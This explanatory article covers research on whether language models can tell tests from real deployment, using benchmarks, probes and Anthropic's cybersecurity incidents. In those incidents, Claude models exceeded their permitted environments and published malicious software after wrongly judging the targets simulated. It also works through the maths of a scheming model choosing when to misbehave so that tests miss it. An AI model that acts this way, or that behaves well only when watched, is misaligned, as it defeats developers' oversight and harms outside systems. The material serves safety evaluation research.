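Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Newer models did better in all three families, although Anthropic's oldest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also from the company's smallest range. Li and colleagues built on an earlier benchmark in which AUROCs reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The agent result may matter more for scheming, because an agent with tools has more opportunities to do harm.

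Some of this accuracy may come from differences that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent sessions. A detector that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUROC of about 0.60.

The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in a transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, using about 50 sessions for each pairing of judge and writer. The judges' answers pointed to a test 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. All the sessions were real, so the writer should have made no difference, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect.

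Real use should therefore look easier to recognise in a collection with many sessions written by Claude than in one with many written by Gemini. Li and colleagues recommend taking the real sessions from the same model family as the judge. Where that isn't possible, they apply a small statistical correction, which brought the results for six models closer to those from same-family sessions. The AUROCs in the table are uncorrected.

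In that experiment, about half of the answers about real sessions were wrong. By contrast, three leading models gave an average score above 0.83 to a selection of tests. Models seem to favour the answer "test", possibly because the question suggests it. AUROC is less sensitive to this bias than a count of correct answers, because it depends only on whether tests score higher than real use. It would still be affected if the question pushed models towards "test" more for some transcripts than for others.

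A model can also give different answers about the same transcript, depending on which feature the question asks about. On two benchmarks built from practical tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" 0 to 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. The tasks looked useful but were presented like a benchmark, so a schemer would have to decide which impression to trust.

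Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but a schemer would have a reason to hide its ability. A schemer at work would also have different evidence, because it would have to decide before the conversation ended but, as an agent, might be able to look for more clues.

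### Signals inside the model

Probes can measure evaluation awareness without asking the model anything. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell tests from deployment in Llama 3.3 70B, using six sets of examples. On a standard collection of excerpts, the best probe from each set had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83. The researchers chose the best of 80 layers using that same collection, which probably inflates the scores slightly.

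One probe had an AUROC of 0.82. Classifying the excerpts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.58, and counting special characters gave 0.60, so these surface features don't explain the probe's accuracy. The probe still misclassified some real users' messages as tests. These messages were maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four collections of prompts designed to test models for deception. The share of prompts it classified as tests was 37%, 81%, 94% and 100%. The collection with the lowest rate had short prompts about fairly ordinary situations. In some collections, conversations in which a model had already acted deceptively looked more like tests than honest ones did. The researchers consider this finding tentative. If it holds more widely, a scheming model would find good opportunities to misbehave especially hard to distinguish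 from tests, because the opportunity itself would make a situation look staged.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar signal in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the probes on real chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. But the chats and benchmark questions also differed in subject and format, and the probes may have partly responded to that.

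The signal was already present in two models before any fine-tuning, and it became stronger when developers trained them on example answers. Models therefore seem to learn some of the difference between tests and ordinary use from pretraining text. They don't need a hidden goal to acquire this part of a schemer's trigger.

The probes were poor predictors of what the models would write. An automated judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" side in four models, three of them more often mentioned being tested.

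A model may thus detect that it is in a test without mentioning it, which would make its written reasoning an unreliable guide to whether it has done so. The weak correlation could also mean that the probe detects a general resemblance to a benchmark rather than the model's judgement about its own situation.

### Doubts about being deployed

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in a system prompt that they were deployed, then asked whether they were in a test or real use. The models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. They did so 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the prompt contained text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, than when it contained ordinary writing. In a separate comparison of three models, versions that reasoned before answering classified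 the setting as a test 9 to 31 points more often than versions that didn't.

These answers were not mistakes, because every prompt came from an experiment. But a model that distrusted true statements about deployment as much as false ones would often fail to recognise real deployment. Reasoning models were more suspicious, but this doesn't prove they were more accurate, since the comparison included no real deployment.

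Baek and colleagues use these results to question whether apparent scheming in experiments is really scheming. A schemer that suspects a test should behave well, whatever the system prompt says, although Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated one might not act on every suspicion. Models that suspect a test and misbehave anyway may be producing the dramatic result that researchers seem to want. If so, misbehaviour after a statement such as "you are deployed" is weak evidence that a model has learned real deployment as a trigger.

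Results from newer models suggest that some tests are much more convincing than others. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra generate a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used staged scenarios instead. The table shows how often the models' written reasoning showed awareness of a test.

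| Situation | Model | Aware of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed sessions with simulated tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed sessions with simulated tools | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

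The first row isn't a strict baseline for Astra because the original sessions came from several models. OpenAI puts more weight on another comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was shown the original and simulated endings of a session side by side and had to pick the original. It picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, so its accuracy was 57.4%. AUROC is the chance of ranking a pair correctly, so this corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.57. That is far below the figures for collections of unrelated transcripts, although a stronger judge might do better.

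Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations appeared to separate tests from real use in most cases, but the effects on its behaviour were modest.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

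Models can also treat real environments as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's computers. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

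These incidents give rare evidence of how models judge whether their surroundings are real when a mistake has consequences. The models were not scheming; Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

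Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. It did the same for an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system.

| Model | Evidence judged real during the incident | Evidence judged real in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The gap for Mythos 5 is partly due to the method, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original model was free to ignore it, and did so 27% of the time. But the original model also interpreted 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation. The comparison is fairer for the research model, since it covers a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. Both models could recognise much of the evidence, but they discounted it when it conflicted with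 what they had been told and with their plan.

Anthropic also added stronger signs of a real system and replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the attack. In 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, yet it still went beyond its permitted environment in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

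Mythos 5 may not have sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It admitted possible real harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its activations also found weak signs of unspoken doubt. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on the models' own statements, and that reckless pursuit of the task was also to blame.

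Recognising a real system did not always lead to restraint. The research model stopped its attack when it noticed a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it had reached a real company and continued because it assumed the organisers had made the company part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but made a similar assumption about its targets. These two models misjudged whether they were authorised to act, which is separate from whether the target is real.

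Anthropic suggests that training may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many training tasks take place in simulated environments. For the Claude models, this belief made harmful actions seem acceptable. The same bias would have the opposite effect on a schemer, which would behave well because it thought it was in a test. The schemer would mistake fewer tests for real deployment but would miss more real opportunities to misbehave.

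### An error budget for a schemer

Suppose a schemer gives each situation a score for how real it seems, and acts when the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that acting in any test exposes it and that its errors on different tests are independent. If its false alarm rate is f, its chance of exposure within n tests is

$$
P(\text{exposure}) = 1-(1-f)^n
$$

With a false alarm rate of 1%, 300 tests expose the schemer with a probability of 95%. At 0.01%, the probability is only 3%.

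A lower false alarm rate also means a lower hit rate. A common simplification is that scores for tests and for real use follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. The hit rate h then depends only on the AUROC, written A, and the false alarm rate:

$$
h = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\big)
$$

If scores for tests and real use follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.89 means their averages are 1.73 standard deviations apart. To mistake only 1% of tests for real use, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average test score. That is 0.59 above the average score for real use, so only about 28% of real deployments are recognised. If only 0.01% of tests may be mistaken for real use, the threshold rises to 3.72 and the share of real deployments recognised falls to 2.4%.

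| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Replayed coding sessions, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 0.03% |
| 0.76 | Lowest result from Li and colleagues | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.89 | Highest result from Li and colleagues | 28% | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | Agent transcripts in the earlier benchmark | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | Hypothetical | 83% | 33% |

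On these figures, a schemer would rarely act. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would have to pass up nearly 98% of its real opportunities to have a 97% chance of getting through 300 tests. If developers tested it only with replays as convincing as OpenAI's, it would act even less often with the same caution, on about 3 opportunities in 10,000.

A low hit rate offers little protection if a single act could do lasting damage. At a hit rate of 2.4%, the schemer would act about 24 times in 1,000 real opportunities and have a 95% chance of acting at least once in the first 125. A low hit rate is a much greater obstacle to a plan that requires many copies of the model to act at the same time.

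Developers can respond by running more tests. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about 30,000 independent tests would again have a 95% chance of exposing the schemer. OpenAI's simulation was larger, but many of its tasks may have offered nothing a schemer would want.

### How the assumptions change the result

Errors on different tests are unlikely to be independent. A set of 300 tests might consist of ten scenarios with 30 variations each. If the model classifies every variation of a scenario the same way, the developers have in effect run only ten tests. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of exposure then falls from 95% to about 10%. In real use, a hit rate of 2.4% could likewise mean that the model misbehaves in every session with a few customers and never with the rest.

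The assumption of equal spread matters even more. The same AUROC of 0.89 is compatible with very different hit rates at strict thresholds.

| Spread of scores in real use | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide as in tests | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| Equal | 28% | 2.4% |
| Twice as wide as in tests | 58% | 31% |

Existing benchmarks can't show which row is closest to the truth. Li and colleagues' scores are averages of at most five answers, so they can take only six values, and 413 test transcripts are far too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

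A wider spread is plausible if some real situations contain evidence that testers can't easily fake. Suppose 5% of deployments contain such evidence and no test does. A schemer could act in all of those cases and no others, with a hit rate of 5% and no false alarms. But it would have to know which evidence is impossible to fake. The explicit statement that stopped Mythos 5 would not qualify, because a tester could easily add the same sentence to a simulation.

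The calculation also assumes that developers notice every false alarm and understand what it means. If they recognise only half of them, 300 tests at a false alarm rate of 1% have a 78% chance of exposing the schemer. Developers may also catch misbehaviour in real use. If monitoring detects one in ten acts of misbehaviour, the schemer is more likely than not to be caught by its seventh act.

Finally, the schemer has to set its threshold without knowing its own error rates. Training gives it no examples of real deployment, and it can't safely experiment by acting in situations that might be tests. More careful checking would take more computation and might improve its accuracy, but it still wouldn't know how accurate it was. If it believed its false alarm rate was 0.01% when the true rate was 1%, it would expect to pass 300 tests but would almost certainly fail at least one.
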